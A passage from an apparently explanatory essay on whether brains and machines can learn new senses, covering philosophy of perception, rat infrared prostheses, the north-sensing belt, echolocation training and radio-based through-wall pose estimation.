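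Some philosophers would want this difference to be observable, and Grice suggests how it could be. If a Martian first used its lower eyes late in life, while its upper eyes were not working, it might have to relearn which things to call blue. But a robot could behave the same way without experiencing anything. If engineers replaced its ultrasonic probe with an X-ray detector, its network would need retraining before it could find cracks again, but this would show only that the two signals need different processing.

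O'Callaghan (2021) says there is no satisfactory account of what makes one sense different from another. Macpherson (2010), in *Taxonomising the Senses*, thinks there is no need to choose between the criteria, and rejects the idea that only a few distinct senses are possible. That seems a sensible approach to the robot, whose stimulus is close to that of hearing but whose organ is very different. Whether we call its ability a new sense or very high-pitched hearing matters little here, because unaided people cannot use 5 MHz echoes to find hidden cracks.

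### Perceiving by moving

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, distinguish the senses by how sensory input changes when the perceiver moves. They imagine engineers steering a submersible around the wreck of the *Titanic* after a sea monster has scrambled the cables to its cameras, sonar and robot arms. The engineers can no longer tell where each signal comes from, but they can work it out by pulling levers and watching what changes. O'Regan and Noë think the brain is in a similar position, because nothing about a nerve signal itself makes it visual or auditory.

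Sensorimotor contingencies are the rules that connect movements with changes in the sensory signal. When people walk forward, the image on the retina expands, and when they blink, it goes blank. Blinking does not affect sounds, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. Other rules depend on the object. For example, a round coin projects an ellipse when it tilts. According to the sensorimotor theory, perceiving means exploring the world with a practical mastery of these rules, and each sense has its own set.

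Ultrasound has such rules too. Suppose a small flaw lies at depth *d*, and the probe is on the surface at a distance *x* from the point directly above it. The sound travels to the flaw and back at speed *c*, so the delay is

*t* = 2√(*d*² + *x*²) / *c*.

The echo from a flaw 30 millimetres deep in steel returns after 10.2 microseconds when the probe is directly above it and 11.5 when the probe is 16 millimetres to one side. As the probe slides past the flaw, this delay falls and then rises. The echo from the far side of a flat plate keeps the same delay however far the probe slides. It disappears when the robot lifts the probe off the metal, but electrical noise in the receiver persists. A robot that had mastered these rules could tell a flaw from the far side, and either from noise, by moving its probe.

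A system whose sensor has never moved has had no chance to learn how movement changes its readings. A thermostat affects its own reading by heating the room, but it can't use this one connection to explore anything. The crack-finding network worked on recorded scans and never controlled a probe, so by this standard it didn't perceive cracks, even though it found every one in the test. A robot that moves its probe and chooses where to look next might perceive cracks but find fewer of them. So a system can have a skill without what O'Regan and Noë call perceiving. Perceiving in their sense doesn't require constant movement. A person with a motionless hand around a bottle can feel that it is a bottle, because they know how the feeling would change if the hand slid up to the neck.

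O'Regan and Noë apply their theory to machines. In their view, a guided missile has a kind of mastery, because its guidance system adjusts correctly when a left turn shifts the target's image to the right. Visual awareness also requires using this mastery in thinking and planning, and a machine that did so would be visually aware. A driver deep in conversation, for example, can steer around traffic without noticing that the car ahead is red, and becomes aware of the colour only when they use it in what they think, say or decide.

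One difficulty is that "mastery" is vague. O'Regan and Noë concede that even a broken guidance system has an "ineffectual mastery" of its signals, and that what counts as mastery depends on the system's purpose. Another is that people seem to experience much that they aren't attending to, which an account that explains awareness by use may leave out. The theory does suggest that people could gain a new sense by moving about with a new device, and experimenters have tried this with belts that vibrate on the side facing north.

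### A sense for program code

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who sees intelligence as the work of many cooperating subsystems, proposed giving an AI a sensory modality for computer code, a sense with no physical organ. He explained the idea in a mailing-list post, *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000), and included it in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002).

The model for this modality is human vision. The eye has about 100 million rods and 5 million cones, but only about a million fibres leave it, so the retina does a lot of processing. Early layers pick out contrasts between neighbouring points, and later layers use these to find edges and movement, and eventually whole objects. For code, the bottom layer would be the program itself. The next layers would detect simple features, such as whether an instruction checks that a memory address is valid before using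 it, and higher layers would detect search trees or qualities like modularity. One method Yudkowsky suggested was to run each line on a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones to build a statistical picture of what the line does. Human programmers read line by line, reasoning about what each line is supposed to do, and lose track unless the program is very small. An AI with this modality would take in as much of the program at once as its working memory allowed.

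Yudkowsky thinks the main purpose of a modality is to recognise the same thing under different conditions. His example is colour vision. Describing how natural surfaces reflect light takes about five to seven numbers, but the eye records only three. Yudkowsky adopts the psychologist Roger Shepard's explanation that three are enough because natural light varies in three main ways, for instance between direct sun and bluish shade. With three channels, the visual system can correct for the lighting and see a surface as the same colour at noon and at sunset.

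A modality for code would have to do something similar with programs. In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), each number is the sum of the two before it. One program finds the 30th number by calling itself to find the 29th and the 28th, and each of those calls makes further calls. Another program keeps the last two numbers and adds them repeatedly. The two programs look different, but Yudkowsky wanted the AI to perceive them as the same piece of code, much as a person sees a tilted chess pawn as the same pawn.

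A forum post, *Sensory modality for code*, explores how this could be done but doesn't solve the problem. It begins with football-playing robots and an overhead camera. The camera's signals are not yet a modality, because the AI can't use them until a program has grouped pixels into shapes, combined shapes into robots, converted the robots' positions into places on the field and tracked them over time. This process discards details the AI doesn't need, such as the robots' texture.

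Deciding what to throw away is much harder with code. The post suggests replacing groups of instructions with boxes labelled with what they do, then grouping the boxes in the same way. But it offers no method for producing the labels. Finding a shorter description is easy, but it may still mix up what the code does with how it happens to do it. Ideally, the AI could rewrite the program from the description alone.

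Whether the two Fibonacci programs are "the same" depends on whether speed is part of what a program does. To find the 30th number, the program that calls itself makes over 1.6 million calls, while the other needs about 30 steps. Also, no procedure can determine for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output. Yudkowsky's paper contains a good reply to this second problem, which is that a modality needn't work on every possible program. Human vision beyond its first layer is also useless on random pixels. But this reply doesn't help decide whether speed should count.

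Yudkowsky did not count compilers, spreadsheets or the chess program Deep Blue as modalities, because he thought a modality exists within a larger system that forms concepts from what the modality detects. This is close to Matthen's requirement that the senses feed into a shared system. But Matthen would still not call the code modality a sense, because it has no receptors. For the same reason, he excludes the "number sense", by which people and other primates estimate how many things there are.

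In the ordinary meaning of the word, a new sense requires both a sensor and suitable processing, so neither the thermostat, which lacks the processing, nor the code modality, which lacks the sensor, qualifies. The code modality is more interesting for judging intelligence because a human reader can see every character of a program. Any skill that an AI gained from the modality and people could not learn would therefore be processing-limited. Such a skill might still not be evidence of learning ability, because Yudkowsky expected programmers to design the early modalities, and an AI doesn't learn what its programmers build in.

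### What it is like

A robot could meet Matthen's conditions and still have no experience of ultrasound. Even in people, some perceptual skill can exist without conscious experience. Matthen describes patients with brain damage who lack conscious visual experience but can still use vision to guide their actions. They have only part of the skill that normally comes with seeing, and some of them work out an object's shape indirectly, by noticing how their own hand has adjusted to grip it.

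Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) is the best-known argument that studying a sense from the outside misses something. Nagel says that a creature has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bats find their way by sonar, which is unlike any human sense. A person can imagine hanging upside down and catching insects in their mouth, but they learn only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. Scientific description is meant to be independent of any point of view, while experience is tied to one, so it is hard to see how the description could include the experience. Nagel concludes that nobody yet understands how experience could be physical, not that it is non-physical. Keeley points out that understanding a bat's experience is a different problem from the usual doubt about other people's minds, because people at least share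 the same senses.

Kathleen Akins objected in *What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* (1993) that nobody can know in advance what a detailed science of bats would leave out. Physiology can show how far a bat's sonar reaches and which differences it can detect, and this already reveals a lot about the bat's perspective. But such findings may describe what a bat can distinguish without conveying what being a bat feels like, which is all Nagel's argument requires.

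We can't tell from Nagel's argument whether there is something it is like to be the robot. If there is, its engineers could know every parameter and still not know what being the robot is like. Otherwise, their account leaves out no experience, even if the robot has learned all there is to learn about cracks.

Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) is about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson argued that because she already knew all the physical facts, what she learns must be a fact that is not physical. A common objection is that she learns an old fact in a new way, as someone who knows that a glass contains water might learn that it contains H₂O.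 Jackson later gave up the argument.

Mary could have sorted ripe tomatoes from green ones before leaving the room, using a meter that displayed wavelengths as numbers. The skill therefore doesn't require the experience of seeing color, and a sorting machine could do as well as Mary. If Jackson's original argument is right, the machine might still lack some knowledge, but its sorting would not show this.

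David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow deny that Mary learns any fact. According to their ability hypothesis, knowing what an experience is like is a kind of know-how. Nemirow describes it as knowing how to imagine the experience, and Lewis adds the abilities to remember the experience and to recognise it when it comes again. Books can't give Mary these abilities, just as they can't teach her to ride a bicycle.

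Earl Conee argued in *Phenomenal Knowledge* (1994) that a person can have the abilities without the knowledge, and vice versa. Someone with no visual imagination can know what red is like while staring at a tomato. Someone good at imagining in-between shades may be able to imagine a red they have never seen, but they don't know what it is like until they imagine it. The first case is difficult for Nemirow's version. Lewis can reply that the person still recognises red, but people can see fine differences of shade that they could not recognise a minute later.

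The ability hypothesis may explain what Mary gains, but it doesn't show that a robot with similar abilities gains the same thing. Lewis and Nemirow mean the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise experiences. Engineers could give the robot a memory of past echoes and a second network that generates the echo of any crack someone describes. But if the robot has no experiences, it can only store, generate and classify echoes.

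### Whether intelligence requires experience

Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave experience out of their definition because they want definitions to be operational, meaning based on what researchers can observe and measure. They set aside what they call the internalist view, on which a machine without subjective experience only simulates intelligence, however well it performs. They don't claim that this view is false, but they object that it offers engineers no test that could come out either way.

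*Learning Skills Humans Cannot* associates the internalist view with the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers look fluent from outside, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, just as simulating a storm on a computer doesn't make anyone wet. Some critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rules and paper. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and still not understand Chinese.

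The storm comparison doesn't apply to the robot's skill. A robot that correctly marks a crack in a pipe has found a real crack that a repair crew can fix. The understanding behind the skill might still be simulated. Searle's argument is mainly about understanding, so extending it to experience requires the further claim that a system can't understand anything without experiencing something.

The operational definition is more useful for comparing machines with people, because researchers can count missed cracks and measure how much practice a learner needs. This doesn't refute internalists, who may use "intelligence" to mean something these measurements don't capture. They can accept that a robot finds more cracks than any inspector and learns new tasks faster, and still deny that it is intelligent. But the two sides would then agree about the robot's learning ability and breadth, and could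 measure both with the same experiments.

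## Whether brains can learn senses they did not evolve

The learning view starts from the claim that a general learner can learn any skill under the right conditions. Brains are the best-known general learners, so researchers can test the claim by giving an animal or a person a signal that their species has never had. The results are easy to overstate, because a rat that learns to find water by infrared light may not use the signal automatically, as it uses its eyes. It may not experience infrared light either, and might only feel a tingling on its face that it uses to find the water.

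### Rerouted eyes and infrared detectors

*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reviews experiments in which Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from an existing sense, vision, to the auditory cortex of ferrets. They operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound to that cortex. When the ferrets were adults, light produced activity in their auditory cortex, and patches of cells there responded to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex normally do.

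The group later trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets still recognised lights as lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay on the rewired side. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex as well almost eliminated the response to light, but not the response to sound. The ferrets were therefore using the rewired auditory cortex to see, at least to detect light. However, they were rewired on their first day of life, and they still saw with the eyes they had evolved.

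Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis (2013) tested adult rats with infrared light, which rats cannot normally detect. *Perceiving invisible light through a somatosensory cortical prosthesis* describes how they fixed an infrared detector to each rat's head and connected it to electrodes in the part of the cortex that responds to the whiskers. Stronger infrared light produced faster electrical pulses, up to 400 a second.

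The six rats had learned to get water by poking their noses into whichever of three ports was lit. After the operation, the ports emitted infrared light instead. At first the rats chose at random and sometimes scratched their faces when the pulses began. They took 26 days on average to pass 70% correct, and their accuracy eventually rose from 41% to 93%. They also started sweeping their heads from side to side to find the source.

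For two of the rats, the team sometimes left the infrared light on but switched off the pulses. Accuracy fell from 69% to 8%, which is below the 33% expected from guessing because the rats mostly made no choice. This rules out that they were seeing the light with their eyes. Accuracy also fell when the pulses came at a constant rate, so the rats had been using the strength of the light as well as its presence.

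Rats learned much faster with four detectors than with one. In *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function*, Thomson, Zea and colleagues (2017) placed four detectors around the head and connected each to a different place in the cortex. Rats with electrodes in the whisker area reached 85% correct in about 4 days, compared with 22 days for rats with one detector. Rats with electrodes in the visual cortex took 1.3 days.

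The fastest rats had already practised the same task with visible light. When the team trained six new rats without this practice, three with electrodes in each area, both groups took about 4 days. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that the fastest rats were mainly transferring that earlier learning, rather than benefiting from a visual cortex that is better at learning about light of any kind.

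The rats could also combine the new signal with ordinary vision. In a harder task, one port emitted infrared light, another emitted visible light, a third emitted both and the fourth emitted neither. Only the port with both gave water. Three rats with electrodes in the visual cortex averaged 93.5% correct over their best sessions, though only after the researchers had enlarged the chamber, made the detectors less sensitive and adjusted the pulses. Other rats, with electrodes in the whisker area, could still use their whiskers to judge the width of an opening.

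### An extra colour receptor

Genetic changes can add a new signal without electrodes. Mice normally have two types of cone, the receptors that make colour vision possible. Gerald Jacobs, Jeremy Nathans and colleagues replaced one of the mouse pigment genes with the human gene for a pigment sensitive to longer wavelengths. Scientific American's *Now You See It* explains that they tested only females because the gene is on the X chromosome. A female with one altered and one normal X chromosome has some cones with the human pigment and some with the mouse pigment it replaced, which gives her three types of cone in all.

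The mice had to pick the panel whose colour differed from the other two. Review of Optometry reports that altered mice chose correctly 80% of the time and unaltered mice only a third of the time, which is no better than guessing. The altered mice had the extra pigment from birth, but in a later experiment Katherine Mancuso and colleagues injected a gene for a missing pigment into the eyes of two adult squirrel monkeys. Ophthalmology Times reports that the treatment gave them red-green vision. Some female squirrel monkeys naturally have three types of cone, so the monkeys' brains may have been prepared for the extra signal in a way that the mice's were not.

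Better discrimination doesn't have to mean that the animals see new colours, as *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* points out. The cones with the new pigment are scattered among the others, so a red panel might look grainier to a mouse without looking red. The paper also explains how a visual system could discover that it has a new type of cone when nothing labels the cones. Responses to natural images are more strongly correlated between some cones than others, and an algorithm can use these differences to count the types and sort the cones. Nobody has shown that the brain does this.

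### What people have learned to do

In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues connected a television camera to a grid of 400 vibrating pins in the back of a dentist's chair. Blind people who sat in the chair felt the camera's image as a pattern on their skin. With training, they learned to recognise and locate objects. They received the visual information through touch, a sense they already had.

Echolocation needs no device, because the echoes of a tongue click are within the range of human hearing. Norman, Thaler and colleagues (2021), in *Human click-based echolocation*, trained 12 blind and 14 sighted people in 20 sessions over ten weeks. The participants learned to judge the size and orientation of objects and to find their way through virtual mazes using recorded clicks. Both groups improved, and neither blindness nor age (21 to 79) clearly limited how fast they learned. Some participants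 performed almost as well as experienced echolocators on some tasks. Three months later, all the blind participants said their mobility had improved.

People have no established sense of the Earth's magnetic field. The feelSpace belt has a compass and 30 small vibrators, so the wearer always feels north as a vibration at the waist. In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (König, Schumann and colleagues, 2016), nine people wore the belt all day for seven weeks, while five others did the same amount of outdoor navigation without one. Before and after the seven weeks, everyone followed a winding path of about 20 metres while memorising numbers, then tried to walk back to the start. Wearing the belt did not significantly improve performance, even after training.

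The brain scans are also hard to interpret. All 14 people wore a belt in the scanner while navigating a virtual space. After the seven weeks, areas involved in planning movement were less active, which König and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of greater efficiency. But the change over time did not differ significantly between those who had trained with the belt and those who had not, so the belt may not have caused it. The group that trained with the belt had more REM sleep on the first night of training, which fits with learning a practical skill, but a second measure of sleep changed in the opposite direction to the team's prediction.

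A path of 20 metres may have been too short, since people can track their turns over that distance using the balance organs in the inner ear. *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (Schmidt, König and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a large virtual city. The 27 people who had worn the belt in daily life for six weeks and the 26 who had never worn one explored the city for two and a half hours.

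| Task | Advantage of the belt group (difference between medians) |
|---|---|
| Pointing north, with the belt off | Error smaller by 80° |
| Pointing to buildings | Error smaller by 10° |
| Putting buildings back in place | Direction better by 8°, distance by 22 metres, orientation by 28° |
| Finding a route | Faster by 44 seconds |

The largest difference is the least informative, because nobody had told the control group where north was. Schmidt and colleagues describe the effects in the other tasks as small relative to the variation between people. The belt was on during those tasks, so part of the advantage may have come from feeling north at that moment, not from knowing the city better. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and only the belt group had spent six weeks practising navigation. Their statistical tests also treated each trial as a separate observation,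 about 3,000 per group in the pointing tasks, although the trials came from only 53 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Even so, the belt group did better on every task, which is reasonable evidence that people can use a signal for north.

Recent devices for seeing infrared light need less learning. In 2025 Ma and colleagues reported in *Cell* that they had made contact lenses containing nanoparticles that convert infrared light into visible light. Wearers could recognise flashing infrared signals and tell which direction the light came from. They could see the signals at once because their eyes received ordinary visible light. Another version turned three infrared wavelengths into blue, green and red. The lenses worked only with bright infrared sources, and they blurred fine detail because the particles scatter light so close to the eye.

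Other researchers want to put the converter inside the eye. *Multispectral infrared-to-full-color upconversion expanding human vision*, published in 2026, describes one that turned infrared into enough blue light to activate nerve cells containing a light-sensitive protein, though it was tested on cells and not in people. A 2025 review, *Recent advances in photothermal nanomaterials for ophthalmic applications*, describes a different method, in which gold rods absorb infrared light and heat-sensitive channels respond to the warmth. Blind mice treated this way responded to infrared in their behaviour, and human retinas responded to it in the laboratory.

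### Using a signal automatically

*Can perception be extended to a "feel of north"?* (Witzel, Lübbert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could learn to use a signal for north without thinking about it. The device, called the NaviEar, plays a continuous wind-like sound that changes as the wearer's head turns towards or away from north. If people used it automatically, the sound should affect them even when it was unhelpful, much as people can't help reading a word they are looking at. The wearers found the device easy to use, but after five days of training they were not yet using it automatically.

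Another way to test for automatic use is to see how well people combine a new signal with a familiar one. Suppose someone estimates an object's position by sight with a typical error of *σ*₁, and by a new sound signal with a typical error of *σ*₂. If the errors are independent and neither signal is biased, the best weighted average has an error of

*σ* = *σ*₁*σ*₂ / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²).

If sight has an error of 3 centimetres and sound has an error of 4, the best combination weights sight at 64% and sound at 36%, which reduces the error to 2.4 centimetres. Someone who ignored the new signal would stay at 3 centimetres, and someone who gave it too much weight could do worse.

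When people combine natural senses such as sight and touch, their precision is often close to the best possible. *Towards Human Sensory Augmentation* (Nardini, Scheller and colleagues, 2025) reports that adults quickly learn to combine new signals with familiar ones and rely less on a signal when it becomes less reliable. But they often fall short of the best possible precision. People also combine some very familiar signals involuntarily, but they don't necessarily do this with new ones.

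More training might close the gap. Participants have used sight and touch together since infancy, but they have used a new device for only a few days or weeks. Nardini and colleagues predict that a new signal will behave more like a familiar one after long and well-designed training, and they cite evidence that some signals have become partly automatic. In the seven-week belt study, wearers said they needed to concentrate on the vibration less and less. But people can misjudge how automatically they do something, which is why Witzel and colleagues developed their tests.

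### Experiencing something new

Eight of the nine people who wore the belt for seven weeks said they had developed a new sense of space, and none of the controls did. One wrote that space was "getting wider and deeper". They described knowing how places were arranged around them, including places they could not see, rather than feeling the magnetic field. These reports fit the sensorimotor theory that perception depends on learning how signals change with movement. But the wearers knew that they had an unusual device and answered questions about it every week, so their expectations may have caused some of the change. Controls wearing a belt that gave useless vibrations would have made a better comparison.

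Bach-y-Rita's volunteers similarly reported that when they controlled the camera themselves, they came to experience objects as in front of them instead of on their backs. Some philosophers and psychologists think this is more like reading than seeing. A reader looks at marks on paper and thinks about the people in the story without gaining a new sense.

Users' reports may also depend on whether they have ever been able to see. Peter Meijer, who invented The vOICe, a device that turns camera images into sound, wrote in a comment on the blog post *I can feel the light!* that some experienced users who lost their sight later in life report something like seeing light. He knew of no such reports from people born blind. One blind user did describe "seeing" a dropped crochet hook and her own hand reaching down for it. It isn't clear whether she meant a visual experience or only that she knew where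 things were.

Rats cannot describe what they feel. Thomson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether their trained rats experienced a new sense or had merely learned what a sensation in their whiskers meant.

The clearest evidence of a new experience comes from an experiment that gave people no new information about the world. Human cones for middle wavelengths overlap in sensitivity with the other two types, so natural light never excites them alone. In 2025 Fong and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that they had excited them alone, using a laser that tracked the eye's movements and aimed at individual cones. All five participants saw a blue-green more intense than any natural colour, which the team named "olo". They had to dilute it with white before they could match it to the closest light of a single wavelength. When the researchers deliberately made the laser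 miss its targets, the participants saw the laser's ordinary green. Some vision scientists object that olo is a very saturated green, not a new colour.

People can therefore gain a new experience or a new skill without the other. Those who saw olo could not use it to find anything, and the contact lenses gave people information about infrared light while showing them only familiar colours. Experiments have clearly shown that animals and people can learn to use new signals, but have only partly shown that this use becomes automatic. The evidence that people who use a new signal also gain a new kind of experience comes mainly from a few people's own reports.

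### How much brains reorganise

Makin and Krakauer argue that the brain does not rewire itself so that one region takes over the work of another, although popular accounts often explain these results that way. They accept that learning strengthens and weakens existing connections, but they count a change as reorganisation only if a region receives a new input and performs a computation that it does not perform in a normal brain, and this affects behaviour.

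The ferrets come closest to meeting this definition, but they only had to detect a light, which doesn't require cells that distinguish the angles of edges. Sur and colleagues themselves suggested that the main sensory areas all perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. Makin and Krakauer agree, and doubt that the same operation would have worked in a region with a different structure. This explanation fits the learning view fairly well, since a general learner needs operations that work on many kinds of input, but it gives less support to the idea that any part of the brain can learn anything.

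Blind people are the best-known human example. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and in one experiment, magnetic pulses over this area doubled their reading errors. But Makin and Krakauer point out that such pulses also affect neighbouring areas and can disrupt blind people's understanding of words, so the errors may have had nothing to do with touch. Sighted people who learned Braille also used a "visual" word-recognition area when reading with their fingers, so that area may have been able to handle touch all along. Children born with dense cataracts provide even stronger evidence against the visual cortex taking on a completely different job. Some had surgery as late as age 12, yet they could see a little immediately and were susceptible to some visual illusions.

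Supporters of reorganisation often rely on maps that show which part of the body each patch of cortex responds to. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* describes monkeys that had lost all feeling in an arm and whose cortical area for the face had spread 10 to 14 millimetres into the area for the arm. A 2026 review of facial paralysis, *Beyond motor recovery*, reports that changes in patients' motor maps correlate with the severity of their symptoms.

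Makin and Krakauer reply that such maps usually show only the strongest response at each point. If a patch of cortex gets 60% of its input from the hand and 40% from the face, the map labels it "hand". If the hand is lost, the label changes to "face", even though the input from the face was there all along. A map can therefore change a lot while the underlying connections change very little.

In a more direct challenge, Norman, Hartley and Thaler (2024) scanned the 26 people from the echolocation study before and after their ten weeks of training. The main visual area responded more to echoes afterwards in both sighted and blind people, which the researchers argue is hard to reconcile with a cortex strictly divided by sense. Makin and Krakauer could answer that training had strengthened a weak existing connection. To settle the matter, researchers would need to show that disrupting the visual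 area makes trained people worse at echolocating, and that the area is doing something it could not do before.

Whoever is right, a brain can learn to use a new signal without the signal taking over the area that receives it. Thomson and colleagues recorded 76 neurons in the whisker area of two of the rats that had learned to use infrared, and 63 still responded to the whiskers.

### What follows for people and machines

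After six weeks with a vibrating belt that signals north, people can use that direction to find their way. A claim that people cannot learn to sense north therefore has to be about people without equipment. The failures do not show the limits of practice either, because the NaviEar study gave people only five days and the belt wearers were still reporting changes after seven weeks.

But the signals in these experiments were simple, and the tasks, such as finding water or navigating, were familiar. If only one of the belt's 30 vibrators is on at a time, each reading contains at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. The first infrared rats received a single changing number. Even Bach-y-Rita's grid had only 400 points, far fewer than the number of fibres in the optic nerve. Schmidt and colleagues say it is still unclear how well people could learn from more complex signals. So the results don't suggest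 that a person could learn to follow thousands of ultrasonic echo traces at once. They support the first step of the learning view only for signals that engineers have already made easy to use.

The evidence applies only partly to artificial learners. An adult brain has to fit a new signal into its existing senses and connections, while engineers can give a network an input for every echo trace and adjust all its parameters together. Adults' difficulty integrating new signals is therefore little reason to expect the same difficulty in machines.

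The animals' successes don't transfer easily to artificial networks either. The quickest rats learned to find infrared light in about 174 trials, but they already knew the task and had brains that evolved for finding things in space. A network that starts from random parameters has neither advantage, and the one that learned to find cracks went through a million scans. Rats can also learn to find infrared light without losing the use of their whiskers, whereas a network that learns a new task often gets worse at its old ones unless its designers take steps to prevent this.

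## What machines have learned from signals people cannot use

Networks have learned to track people through walls using radio signals and to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors apparently can't do. In every such case, engineers chose the sensor, gathered the data and found a source of correct answers. These results don't show whether one general system could learn to use an unfamiliar sensor without engineers, and most of the research on that question is very recent.

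### Tracking bodies by radio

Radio waves at Wi-Fi frequencies pass through ordinary walls and reflect off the human body. *Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes RF-Pose, a system that uses these reflections to work out how people are standing or moving, even in the next room. It sends out a signal a thousand times weaker than Wi-Fi and picks up the echoes with a horizontal and a vertical row of antennas. It produces 30 pairs of maps a second, showing where the echoes came from. These coarse maps separate distances to about 10 centimetres but directions only to about 15 degrees, which is roughly a metre across at a distance of four metres.

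Training requires correct answers, and people could not supply them here, because marking someone's elbow on an echo map is almost impossible. Zhao and colleagues took the answers from a camera instead:

1. They fixed a web camera to the radio and recorded with both at once, matching pictures to echoes within 7 milliseconds on average. They collected over 50 hours of recordings in 50 places around their campus.
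2. An existing vision network, OpenPose, found the people in each picture. For each of 14 body points, such as the left knee, it produced a map with a confidence score for every pixel.
3. The radio network received 3.3 seconds of echo maps and produced its own 14 confidence maps, drawn from the camera's viewpoint.
4. The training procedure compared the two sets of maps pixel by pixel and changed the radio network's parameters to bring its maps closer to those from OpenPose. The measure of error was cross-entropy, as for the crack-finding network.
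5. After training, the team no longer needed the camera, because the radio network could find the body points from echoes alone.

None of the training recordings showed people behind a wall, but the network still worked there. A wall weakens the echoes but preserves their pattern, and the network is designed to respond to a pattern the same way wherever it appears on the map. To check the network's output, the team had to set up eight more cameras that could see the hidden people.

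The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that drops when the system misses people or raises false alarms. A strict match requires the estimated body points to be closer to their true positions.

| Kind of match | Radio, people in view | Camera, people in view | Radio, through a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 93.3 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| Strict | 70.7 | 72.6 | 66.1 |
| Average over ten levels of strictness | 62.4 | 68.8 | 58.1 |

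The camera network fails completely when a wall blocks its view, so it has no score for that case. The radio network fails when a metal cabinet blocks the signal or people stand too close together.

Following someone behind a wall is an input-limited skill for an unaided person, since no light from the hidden person reaches them. But someone viewing the echo maps on a screen would have the same evidence as the network and still struggle to find an elbow, which suggests a processing limit as well. This is partly because the body reflects these waves like a mirror, so a forearm at the wrong angle sends the signal elsewhere and doesn't appear on the map. The network compensates by combining maps over time. When it had only a fifth of a second of maps, its average score fell from 62.4 to 30.8. Nobody has trained people on the maps long enough to find out how well they could learn to combine them.

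### When borrowed labels limit a network

A network can outperform the network whose answers it was trained on. RF-Pose, trained on OpenPose's answers, scored higher than OpenPose when a loose match counted as correct. OpenPose sometimes detected people in posters and window reflections, and RF-Pose, which uses radio signals, did not learn to make this error.

A short calculation shows how a student can avoid its teacher's mistakes. Let *p* be the probability, given the radio signal, that a knee is at a certain point. Suppose the camera network labels the point wrongly with probability *e*, whatever the signal. With enough examples, cross-entropy training pushes the radio network's output *q* towards the share of examples with that signal that have the label "knee":

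*q* = (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*), so *q* − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − ½).

As long as the teacher is right more often than wrong, *q* is above one half exactly when *p* is. If the teacher is wrong a fifth of the time and the radio signal leaves no doubt, the student's output will be 0.8 where there is a knee and 0.2 where there is none. Treating every output above one half as "knee" then gives the right answer every time.

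The calculation fails if the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern that the student can detect. If the camera network always placed the hips of seated people too high, the radio network could learn to recognise sitting from the echoes and would make the same mistake. The camera network can also mistake a poster for a person, but the radio network does not learn this mistake because a poster reflects radio waves like the rest of the wall.

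Labels also limit what a network learns to output. OpenPose supplies 14 body points, so RF-Pose could not learn from it to measure a heartbeat, although other radio systems do this by tracking the movement of the chest. The network's output can still reveal things that OpenPose never labelled, such as who a person is. Zhao and colleagues trained a second network to recognise 100 people from about two seconds of the radio-based body maps as they walked. It was right 83% of the time with the person in view and 84% through a wall.

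### New rooms and new radios

RF-Pose uses a purpose-built radio. Ordinary Wi-Fi equipment would be cheaper, but its signals depend heavily on reflections from walls and furniture, so the same posture produces different readings in different rooms. In *RePos*, Hou and Ohtsuki (2026) trained and tested a network in the same environment, and its estimates of body points were off by an average of 87 millimetres. When they used another dataset to train the same design in three rooms and test it in a fourth, the error was between 310 and 370 millimetres.

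Most of the error came from locating the person, not from judging their posture. Hou and Ohtsuki therefore built a version with separate networks for posture and location, which reduced the error to between 254 and 296 millimetres. But the location network had still mostly memorised where people stood during training. In the new room, people stood on average 278 millimetres away from where they had stood in the old ones, but the network's average estimate moved by only 13 millimetres. Extra training on one person in the new room reduced the error for nine other people from 291 to 243 millimetres.

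*WiFi-JEPA* (2026) reports similar trouble with another design, whose errors ranged from 248 to 428 millimetres in environments left out of training. These failures are a serious objection to saying that such a network has learned to sense people by Wi-Fi, since part of what it learned was specific to the rooms it was trained in.

Engineers still rely on cameras for labels. The Wi-Fi network in *Seeing Through WiFi* (2026) learned from a vision network, much as RF-Pose did. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIMORPHEUS* that radar that works through walls needs new recordings with synchronised cameras for each new radar setup or environment. They trained a network to generate the radar echoes a given body posture would cause. It can produce extra echoes for postures already recorded with the radar, or echoes for the much larger collections of postures that other researchers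 have extracted from video. Adding generated echoes to the training data reduced the errors of four existing radar networks by 7% to 11%, but the generator also had to learn from paired radar and camera recordings.

### Facts that experts cannot read from the same image

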